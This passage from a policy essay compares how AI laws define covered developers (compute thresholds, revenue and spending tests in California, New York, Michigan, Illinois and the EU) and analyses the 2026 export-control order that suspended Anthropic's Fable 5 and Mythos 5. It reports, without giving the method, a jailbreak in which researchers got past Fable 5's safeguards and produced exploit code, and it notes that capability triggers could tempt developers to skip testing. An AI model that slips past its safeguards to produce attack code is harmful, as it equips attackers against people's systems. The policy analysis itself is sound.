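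The forecasters assumed that developers would keep using more compute for each new model, but some did not need to. So far, leading models below the threshold have been a bigger problem than mediocre ones above it. Many mediocre models may still exceed the threshold, in which case California will have both problems.

### The argument over 10^25

The obvious response is to lower the American threshold to the EU's figure. Anthropic proposed this in its June framework, six months before it published the Claude figures. The framework, written mainly for the federal government, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Covered developers would have to test their models for four risks (biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and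 automated AI research) and hire independent evaluators.

The best-known objection to the proposal came on 17 October 2026, when David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote on social media that a safety bill written by Anthropic was circulating in Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the opening of the post, in which Sacks asks whether 10^25 operations are still the frontier. He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, but that the bill as written "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups.

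Sacks has a point about thresholds based on compute alone. In 2023, 10^25 operations cost about $10 million, which many start-ups can raise, and the price has fallen since. A law with no other condition would soon cover companies whose models are years behind the best.

The second condition in Anthropic's framework would exempt a start-up with $40 million in revenue and a $60 million research budget, even if it trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations. The objection therefore depends on whether the bill kept that condition. Even if it did, Sacks's "eventually" still deserves attention, because an established software company might one day earn $500 million from products with AI features and train an ordinary model of its own with 10^25 operations. It would then be a covered developer, although nobody would call it a frontier company.

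The Claude figures, published seven weeks after the post, weaken the other half of Sacks's argument. His question implies that the frontier has moved well above 10^25 operations, but in compute it has moved much less than outsiders thought. Some of the models that set the frontier in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, and a threshold of 10^25 would probably include many of them. A threshold of 10^26 does protect start-ups, but it also exempts some of the leading models of a company that Sacks would surely count as truly frontier.

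Anthropic has an interest in the outcome because a large developer can bear the cost of compliance more easily than its smaller rivals. The revenue and spending condition reduces this concern by exempting most of those rivals. The lower threshold would also bring more of Anthropic's own models under the rules.

A threshold of 10^25 would soon be outdated, however. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, it falls tenfold in about 15 months, so cutting the threshold to a tenth makes up for little more than a year of progress. Anthropic acknowledges in its framework that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall. It suggests that a government agency should review the criteria at least once a year, and that a capability threshold may eventually make more sense.

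## Revenue and spending tests for large AI developers

Anthropic's framework, like California's law, combines a compute threshold for the model with a financial test, based on revenue or spending, for the company that built it. Lawmakers in other fields have long used company size to decide which companies a rule covers, usually as a proxy for market power or the ability to pay for compliance.

### What company size measures in other laws

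Competition authorities use size as a proxy for market power. Companies planning a merger must normally notify the European Commission if their combined worldwide turnover exceeds €5 billion and at least two of them each have more than €250 million in the EU. Officials use these thresholds to identify which deals to examine, though high turnover does not show that a merger will raise prices. The turnover test for gatekeepers serves a similar purpose.

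Small-business exemptions are based on the burden of compliance. If a law requires a report that takes 500 hours to write, a company with 5,000 employees will hardly notice, but a company with five will lose two and a half weeks of everyone's time. The US Small Business Administration sets size limits for each industry, by revenue or number of employees, and other laws use its definition.

California's consumer privacy law covers any business above a revenue threshold, originally $25 million. It also covers a smaller business that buys, sells or shares the personal data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or that earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing such data. The law can therefore apply to a data broker with ten employees. SB 53, by contrast, imposes its heaviest duties only on developers that meet both the compute and revenue tests, so small developers are exempt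 from those duties.

### From $100 million to $500 million

Early compute thresholds protected small companies without a separate size test, because only well-funded developers could pay for such large training runs. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, described this automatic exemption as attractive for competition reasons. The protection weakens as computing gets cheaper.

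SB 53 had no revenue test when it reached the Assembly's privacy committee in July 2025. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July, records that Senator Wiener agreed to add a threshold of $100 million in annual gross revenue to avoid burdening smaller start-ups. It notes that Anthropic had recently used the same figure in its proposal for transparency rules.

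The committee presented the revenue test as a response to the expert group that Governor Newsom set up after his veto. The experts had written that training compute might work best as an initial filter, but had also warned against "customary developer-level metrics" that ignore the particular features of the AI industry. Gross revenue is one of the most common developer-level metrics.

By September the threshold had risen to $500 million. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 11 September lists the increase among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". Others included dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The stated reason was therefore opposition to the bill, not evidence that companies earning between $100 million and $500 million are less dangerous.

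The September amendments reduced the duties of some developers but also created a lower tier of duties for smaller ones. Under the July amendments, a developer with $50 million in revenue would have had no duties, even if it had trained a model above the compute threshold. The final law requires that developer to publish basic information about the model and report critical incidents. A developer with $300 million in revenue would have needed a safety plan under the July version but does not need one under the final law.

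SB 53 counts the gross revenue of a developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year, whatever they sell. The test is easy to check but lags behind fast-growing companies. A developer that earned $100 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not enter the upper tier until January 2028. A laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no product would stay in the lower tier indefinitely, although it could afford any safety measure in the law.

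### Tests in other states

New York's legislators first chose a measure more closely tied to AI. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* explains that the 2025 text defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train such models. The clause on distilled models therefore also applied only to developers that had already spent that much. The Act exempted accredited universities doing academic research.

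Governor Hochul signed the Act on condition that legislators amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendments replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports. Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* reports that they also removed the clause on distilled models, and that a bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act, matches California's definition. Companies benefit from having one definition to follow, but New York's test now measures a company's revenue instead of its investment in frontier models.

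In Illinois, the revenue threshold also determines which developers must hire an auditor, as Latham & Watkins note. The usual reason for a size test is strongest here, because an audit can cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one. Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, defines a frontier model by either 10^26 operations or a computing cost above $100 million. It would shield developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they meet conditions that include publishing a safety protocol. A broader definition would therefore protect more developers.

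The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) defines a large developer by the dollar value of the computing it has used, priced at US cloud rates at the time of use, rather than by the number of operations. The developer must have built a foundation model with at least $5 million of computing and used at least $100 million of computing in total on foundation models developed in the past 12 months. The bill was still in a House committee in March 2026, according to LegiList's *HB 4668* (2025).

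This test would do better than California's at covering efficient developers. A company that trained ten models for $15 million each would be covered, even if none of them reached 10^26 operations. For each type of catastrophe in the bill, the company would have to assess the model that posed the greatest risk, whether or not it had been released. The Claude models that fall below California's threshold would be subject to such a rule if their developer spent enough overall.

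Michigan's definition refers only to "a person" and does not mention affiliates. A group that spent $180 million could spend $90 million through each of two subsidiaries and argue that neither was a large developer. SB 53 closes this loophole by counting affiliates' revenue.

### The argument for regulating companies

The fullest case for company-based rules is *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, which the Carnegie Endowment published in July 2025. Dean Ball, a policy writer who joined the White House science office after co-writing it, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan propose that a developer's characteristics should determine whether the law applies. Their sample definition covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one.

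The case for revenue and spending tests begins with the difficulty of counting compute. If a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, a legislature has to decide whether the repeated work counts. A developer might also use a covered model to invent a better design, then train a successor with far fewer operations. Questions like these arise whenever training methods change, and two states could answer them differently. Research budgets change too, but the list of companies at the frontier changes much more slowly than the list of models.

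Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some dangers do not come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to screen an employee who sabotages its safety systems. Two models might be dangerous only together, for example if one can act autonomously but lacks knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker one has that knowledge. A rule based on each model's properties would miss these dangers, but a rule for the company could require it to protect its secrets, screen staff and assess how its models work together.

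One argument for company-based AI regulation is that the risks of AI services change more like those of bank products than those of drugs. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because a drug that leaves the factory rarely becomes more dangerous through anything the manufacturer does later. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal controls fail, so financial regulators supervise the institution. AI developers also keep changing their services after release. A company-based law could require regular reports on every model, so regulators would not have to decide when an update amounts to a new model.

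Ball and Ramakrishnan give another reason to be cautious about capability triggers. If a law applied only to developers whose models showed dangerous abilities, developers would have a reason not to test for those abilities. A spending test does not create that incentive, because a company's spending does not depend on what its tests find.

Some proposals would extend the company-based approach. A 2026 article in Lawfare describes a self-regulatory organisation, like the one that supervises American stockbrokers, whose rules would bind all frontier developers. The federal executive branch is considering the idea. The membership test would then matter even more, because a developer that fell outside it would be exempt from all of the organisation's rules.

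### Objections to company-based rules

Three trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, wanted SB 53 to focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. In a letter reproduced in the committee's September analysis, they cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that small entities can build influential and potentially risky models. They also quoted the expert group's warning that a size test could cover large companies from other industries that are only exploring AI. The trade groups had a commercial reason to object, since rules based on model risk would put more of the burden on the large companies' smaller competitors, but the experts had raised the same problems independently.

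Revenue and spending tests can largely avoid covering companies from other industries if they define what counts narrowly. Anthropic's proposal counts only AI-derived revenue, and Ball and Ramakrishnan count only spending on general-purpose AI. Evasion is also manageable. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that courts and regulators already disregard artificial company structures, as when banking rules treat firms under common control as one. There are so few companies at the frontier that it would be obvious if one suddenly split into small subsidiaries.

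Under-inclusion is much harder to solve. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, and that company-based rules might then be necessary but inadequate. They write that they "do not have any very good answer" for regulating the remaining developers, and they favour making critical infrastructure more resistant to attack. Anthropic devotes the second half of its framework to similar defences, which are meant to help wherever a dangerous capability originates, including at companies its trigger misses.

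### Three developers under five tests

The following developers and their figures are invented, as is the assumed price of $40 million for 10^26 operations.

- **A bank** earns $30 billion a year, none of it from selling AI. It used 1.2 × 10^26 operations, costing $48 million, to train a general-purpose assistant for its staff. Its methods were outdated, so the assistant is worse than several free models. In the past year it spent $70 million on training compute and $300 million on AI research, including that compute.
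- **A laboratory** with 60 employees earns $20 million a year. It used 4 × 10^25 operations, costing $16 million, to train a model that is among the best in the world at breaking into computer networks. In the past year it spent $45 million on training compute and $90 million on AI research, including that compute.
- **A distributor** earns $3 billion a year, including $900 million from AI services. It licenses a model that a foreign laboratory trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and publishes the weights for anyone to download. It has never trained a model.

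The table shows whether each developer would face the main duties under each test.

| Test | Bank | Laboratory | Distributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, upper tier: more than 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in revenue | Yes | No, on both counts | No, because it trained nothing |
| RAISE Act as passed in 2025: a frontier model and more than $100 million spent on computing for such models | No, because its model cost $48 million | No, because it spent $45 million | No, because it trained nothing |
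| Michigan HB 4668: one model costing at least $5 million and at least $100 million in total | No, because it spent $70 million | No, because it spent $45 million | No, because it developed nothing |
| Anthropic: more than 10^25 operations, and more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research | No, because it has no AI revenue and too little research | No, because its revenue and research are too small | No, because it developed nothing |
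| Ball and Ramakrishnan: more than $1 billion in AI research | No, because it spent $300 million | No, because it spent $90 million | No, because it spent nothing on developing models |

The only "yes" is for the bank's assistant, the weakest model. The bank would have to write and publish a safety plan for it, which it could easily afford to do, even though free alternatives are more capable. The bank's results depend on the figures chosen. If it spent $1.1 billion on AI research, the last two tests would also cover it.

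Changing the laboratory's figures slightly would not help, because size tests exist to exempt companies like it. In a partly similar real case, SB 53's compute threshold excluded DeepSeek's latest models, as Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) pointed out in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*. US government tests had found those models much easier to hijack and to trick past their safeguards than comparable American ones.

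Under Anthropic's test, only the condition about money exempts the laboratory, since its model is well above 10^25 operations. Exempting it from a yearly audit may be reasonable, but exempting it from protecting the model against theft or reporting a serious incident is harder to justify, because a stolen hacking model does the same damage whatever its developer earned. California's lower tier points to a better arrangement, in which the model's danger would determine whether a developer has basic duties and the developer's size would determine how much more it must do. SB 53 does not impose those basic duties on the laboratory, because its lower tier also requires 10^26 operations.

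The distributor has enough revenue to meet both California's and Anthropic's tests, but it is not a developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that companies that only license or host other developers' models are not frontier developers in New York. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to others for use, modification or copying, which covers the distributor's release. But only frontier developers have a duty to publish a report when a model is deployed.

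The foreign laboratory might have duties of its own, since Crowell & Moring reads the state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state. If the laboratory earned $200 million, it would be in California's lower tier and not need a safety plan. California would also have to enforce the law against a company abroad, after people had already downloaded the weights. A law that required safety checks before such a release would have to place duties on whoever publishes the weights, including companies that have never trained a model.

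## Export controls used on AI models

In June 2026 the US government used export control law, which is meant to keep weapons and sensitive technology from foreign adversaries, to withdraw a particular AI model from the market within hours. No American law described so far lets an official do this. Officials had first applied export controls to AI models seventeen months earlier, when they put the weights of the largest ones on a control list. The two uses relied on different parts of export law and covered very different things.

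### Items, destinations, users and letters

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office behind the 2024 reporting proposal, runs the system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its regulations cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, who will receive it and how they will use it.

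The Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of sensitive items, each with a code. Entry 3A090, for example, covers chips above a certain level of processing performance. An item that is not on the list can still need a licence because of its use. The bureau forbids unlicensed exports for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons programmes, so a pump that needs no licence when shipped to a dairy could need one if the buyer makes nerve gas.

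An export can also take place inside the United States. If an American company gives a Brazilian engineer in Ohio the controlled design of a chipmaking machine, the law treats this as an export to Brazil, known as a "deemed export". The rule applies to anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. It makes sense for engineering knowledge, which people can remember and take home.

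Most of these rules apply to every exporter, but the bureau can also privately notify one company that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. This notice, called an "is informed" letter, takes effect without the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, and that broader public restrictions often follow.

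### The first attempt: listing model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It restricted sales of advanced chips and created entry 4E091, which covered the unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more, the same figure as in Biden's 2023 order.

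The bureau was worried about theft and copying. Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model on their own computers, remove its safeguards more easily and send copies anywhere. A leak could give a terrorist group permanent access to everything the model can do.

The bureau treated compute as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance, but it chose 10^26 mainly because export controls keep a technology from an adversary only if the adversary cannot get it elsewhere, and the weights of smaller models were already stored around the world. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) reports that the bureau did not believe any existing model met the new criteria.

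For the same reason, the bureau exempted all models with published weights, and any closed model less powerful than the best published one. Suppose the best open model performed as well on standard tests as a closed model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. A company could then export, without a licence, the weights of a closed model that took 2 × 10^26 operations. The bureau's threshold could rise above 10^26 but never fall below it, whereas Anderljung and colleagues had suggested one that would fall as algorithms improved. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so the rule would not have covered them.

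This moving threshold suits a law meant to keep technology from rivals, who don't need to steal a model if they can download an equally capable one. It is less suited to safety regulation, because a dangerous model is still dangerous after other models catch up with it, although controlling it may then achieve less.

Companies could also train an open model further without a licence, using up to 2 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the moving threshold, whichever was greater. If the moving threshold stood at 2 × 10^26, the limit would be 5 × 10^25 operations. A firm could then have used 4 × 10^25 operations to make an open model better at hacking and sent the result abroad.

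The rule required a licence for every destination, but made an exception for companies based in 18 allied or partner economies, such as Canada, Japan and Germany, if they met security conditions. Officials would presume denial for most others. The rule also covered models trained abroad on chips made with American technology.

Two activities that the bureau did not restrict became important in 2026. One was using a model over the internet, which the bureau allowed because it wanted users around the world to benefit from American AI while the weights stayed in secure places. The other was giving foreign employees access to the weights, which American companies and those from the 18 allies could do without a licence.

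### Why the Trump administration dropped the rule

Two days before the compliance deadline of 15 May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives three reasons: the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

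Officials did not discuss model weights in the announcement, and their complaints applied at least as much to the limits on chips as to those on weights. They told enforcement staff to ignore the rule and promised a replacement. As a result, the government had no list entry for models to rely on when it wanted to restrict a model thirteen months later.

### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It offered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, to fewer customers. Three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter. The letter required a licence before Anthropic gave either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

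Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Checking users' nationality would have been difficult even with more time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that many people use a model indirectly, through a sales platform or coding tool that passes their requests to it. Anthropic would have had to know the nationality of its customers and of their employees.

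The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a method of getting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Amazon's researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards, found software vulnerabilities and produced code that demonstrated how to exploit them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's account of what happened next, given by David Sacks, the presidential adviser who later attacked Anthropic's safety bill. Sacks called the result a working cyber weapon and said that Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

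Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any jailbreak. The company argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to the whole industry would halt nearly all new releases.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn, cites a person close to the company who said that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. If so, the government changed its mind within three days. That could be reasonable if the jailbreak was new, but officials did not publish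 the evidence needed to judge this.

### What the cited regulation covers

The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The other was section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets the bureau send an "is informed" letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach certain countries' military intelligence services.

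The second provision dates from 2018, when Congress told the president to control American support for foreign military intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security carried out that instruction in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021). The bureau's current text, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, names agencies in ten countries, including Russia's GRU and the intelligence bureau of China's Joint Staff Department.

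The regulation defines a "military-intelligence end use" as work on military equipment, such as making, running or repairing it, in support of one of these services. Searching for flaws in a web browser would not obviously count. But the regulation also covers the risk that an item will reach one of the services, whatever the service does with it. Mayer Brown thinks that risk has a factual basis, given what these models can reportedly do.

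The letter's scope is harder to defend. It used a rule about the spy services of ten countries to justify a licence requirement that covered even civilians in countries such as Norway. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay, notes that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

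Commerce could answer that a spy would hide their name and location when signing up. The bureau used a similar argument in 2025 to justify requiring licenses for exports of chips and weights to every destination, because Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. That argument supports checking foreign customers carefully, but it gives much less support to banning all of them, since section 744.22(b) refers to "specific exports".

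### Is using a model an export?

Even if the models posed the kind of risk that export law covers, the law applies only to exports. Fable 5's users never receive its weights or source code. They type a request and get an answer from a model that stays on servers Anthropic controls.

The bureau had previously treated this kind of access as outside its authority. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies have widely relied on, it said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. According to Harvard Law Review, a 2016 rule also distinguishes "potential access" to a technology from a release of it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote use. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both read the bill as a sign that Congress thought existing law did not go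 that far. The bill supports that reading but doesn't prove it, because legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt about what the law already covers.

One possible reply from Commerce concerns distillation. If a Chinese laboratory can copy much of Fable 5's ability by sending it millions of questions and training on the answers, access may amount to a slow transfer of the model itself. Harvard Law Review objects that the deemed export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation probably does not make a chat a release either.

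The other reply treats the answers as the export. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and a working method of attack might qualify as technology if the law controls the corresponding hacking software. Rozenshtein raised this theory and considers the legal framework "facially plausible". But the letter controlled the models, not particular answers, and named no controlled item that the answers would help to build.

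The order had a stronger legal basis for Anthropic's own foreign employees who work directly with the weights, because giving them access is probably a release of technology under the ordinary rules. Rozenshtein warned, however, that applying the order to them would exclude some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

Other federal powers would not have fitted much better. The Treasury's sanctions already cover some cloud services for Russia, but the statute that authorizes them bars controls on "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. The Harvard Law Review concludes that no single body of law squarely supports the order.

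One customer, an American legal technology firm with developers in Canada, sued the US government (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce withdrew the controls a week after the firm sued.

### How the restrictions ended

Commerce first relaxed the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's second letter, which let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Anthropic said the organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time and kept the ban on Fable 5.

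Officials thus released the version with fewer safeguards before the one with more. That was sensible for an emergency measure, because a vetted power company with a dangerous tool is less of a threat than an anonymous user who can get past the safeguards on a weaker tool. But the new test was whether Commerce trusted the customer, which had little to do with whether anything was being exported.

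On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick's letter allows Commerce to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

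Anthropic also trained an improved classifier, a program that screens requests and answers, which blocked the particular jailbreak in more than 99 percent of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within Commerce, examined the improved safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong". Its verdict shows that the remedy was a better safeguard, which an order about foreign nationals did not require. The original concern may still have been justified, since the Center was assessing the improved version.

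### Safety or politics?

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. After the June letter, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that every day proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. Just Security reports speculation that the government had singled out the company. On the separate supply-chain dispute, Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that a divided appeals panel let the Pentagon exclude Claude and that Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider.

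Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave a different account at a House committee hearing in July. He said the order was based on the department's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He declined to confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House.

The government's treatment of OpenAI supports both sides. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, which suggests that officials were worried about any model's hacking ability and not only about Anthropic. But the government made its request to OpenAI before the launch, and it gave Anthropic an order after Anthropic had already launched. Anthropic's alleged refusal to act voluntarily might explain the difference, and so might hostility towards the company.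 Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell which.

Four House members, two from each party, asked for those criteria on 18 June. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked whether other models had the same capability, whether Commerce had applied the same standard to all of them, and whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before officials identify an emerging technology.

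Kessler told the July hearing that no interagency review had been required, because the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but not necessarily "is informed" letters. That explanation answers the question for the military-intelligence regulation, but not obviously for the other legal ground, the power over emerging technologies, which the four members had asked about.

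### Nationality as a trigger

Export controls were originally meant to stop foreign adversaries from getting something they lack. For weights or blueprints, nationality is a rough but relevant proxy for that risk. A jailbreak, however, works equally well for a user of any nationality. The table applies the letter of 12 June to four hypothetical people.

| Person | Did Anthropic need a licence to give this person access? | Was this person a likely threat? |
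|---|---|---|
| An American citizen who sells hacking tools to criminals | No | Yes |
| A Russian intelligence officer using an American's account | Yes, but checking the account holder's passport would not reveal it | Yes |
| A Canadian who writes software for a law firm | Yes | No |
| A foreign researcher at Anthropic who repairs the safeguards | Yes, until 26 June for Mythos 5 and 30 June for Fable 5 | No, and the repair may depend on such people |

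The letter restricted access by nationality, so it covered harmless foreigners and left out American criminals. In practice it still stopped those criminals, but only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality and disabled the models for everyone. If the company had been able to check every user's nationality, it could have kept Fable 5 running for Americans with the flaw still in place, which would have made the order less effective as a safety measure.

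The shutdown also took a tool away from people who defend computer networks, while attackers could turn to other models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models are six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capability. It also reports that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. A half-year lead has some value if developers use the time to fix their software, but they can do that better with access to the strongest models.

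### Speed without a procedure

Lutnick's letter still took two models off the market in an evening, which no AI safety statute could have done in June 2026. California's SB 53 requires reports and safety plans but does not let the state block a model. New York's law had not taken effect, and the European Commission's power to block a model's access to the EU market began only in August.

An "is informed" letter also avoids the need to choose a proxy such as training compute, revenue or user numbers, because it names the model. Commerce could have written just as quickly to the developer of the hypothetical hacking model with 200 customers, a model that nearly every other test in this field would miss.

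The disadvantage is that nothing settles in advance what the official may decide, a problem Frederick Schauer associated with deciding case by case. Spencer Fane notes that the withdrawal letter contains no criteria for bringing the controls back and gives no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic's customers had no say in losing access, and other developers learned nothing about what would expose them to the same order. The EU's gatekeeper procedure is slow, but a company knows the test, can argue against designation and can appeal to a court.

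Anthropic did not object to the power itself, and said in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein likewise wants Congress to set standards and a defined process. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could, on its own, identify the technical features that worry it and publish a temporary entry on the control list for models that have them, so that all developers would face the same test.

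### The voluntary framework

The government already had the beginnings of a general scheme. Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed the order that identifies "covered frontier models" by their hacking ability. Under its voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to others. Officials and the developer may choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, as happened with GPT-5.6. The order expressly rules out any mandatory licence or advance approval.

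The June letter made cooperation look less voluntary. Asked at the July hearing how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Spencer Fane calls the framework coercive in practice. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted the limited launch of GPT-5.6 but said the process was not quite optimal. Some European legislators concluded that Washington held a "kill switch" over AI their countries depend on and that the EU needed its own.

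By October, a Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), treated the arrangement as de facto licensing. In early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the arrangement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

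The framework is triggered by a model's measured skill at hacking, which is a much more direct indicator of danger than nationality. But the threat behind the framework still depends on export law. A developer that sold a dangerous model only to Americans, with no foreign staff or users, could decline to take part, and the bureau would have no export to license.

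## How laws correct a category that no longer fits

The Commerce Department dealt with Fable 5 by writing to its developer, which did not require a category. Laws that rely on a category need a way to change it when it no longer fits. Some let officials change the numerical threshold, and some let them add or remove a single company or model. Others leave any change to the legislature.

### Changing the number

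The Digital Services Act gives officials the narrowest power. Article 33 requires the European Commission to adjust the threshold of 45 million users if the EU's population rises or falls by at least 5 percent from its 2020 level. The new threshold must be a tenth of the population, rounded to a whole number of millions. About 447 million people lived in the EU in 2020, so the population would have to change by roughly 22 million. It has grown by only a few million since then, and the Commission has not needed to use the power.

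The Commission also could not use this power to respond to a new danger. If chatbots with 10 million users turned out to mislead more voters than social networks with 100 million, the threshold would stay the same. The Commission may also prescribe how companies count their users, which could decide close cases such as Roblox, but companies still use their own methods.

Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the training threshold when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The threshold is still 10^25 floating-point operations, but the Commission can raise or lower it by a "delegated act", which it writes itself and which takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states object, normally within three months. The process could take less than a year. The Commission has this power for five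 years from August 2024, and it renews automatically unless the Parliament or the member states oppose the renewal.

Changing the threshold does not make compute a better proxy. Lowering it to 10^24 would cover more of the efficient models that can do serious damage, but also many mediocre ones. Someone has to examine individual models to tell them apart.

### Deciding about one model

The AI Act lets the Commission do this in both directions. When a developer notifies the Commission that its model is above the threshold, it can argue that the model's particular characteristics mean it does not pose systemic risk. The bank in the earlier example would have a good case, because its staff assistant is outdated and rather poor. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model stays in the top tier.

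The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as top-tier using the criteria in Annex XIII, such as test results. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, whose independent experts advise on general-purpose models. The panel can send an alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for the top tier, but the Commission decides whether to designate it. A developer who disagrees can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new and detailed reasons.

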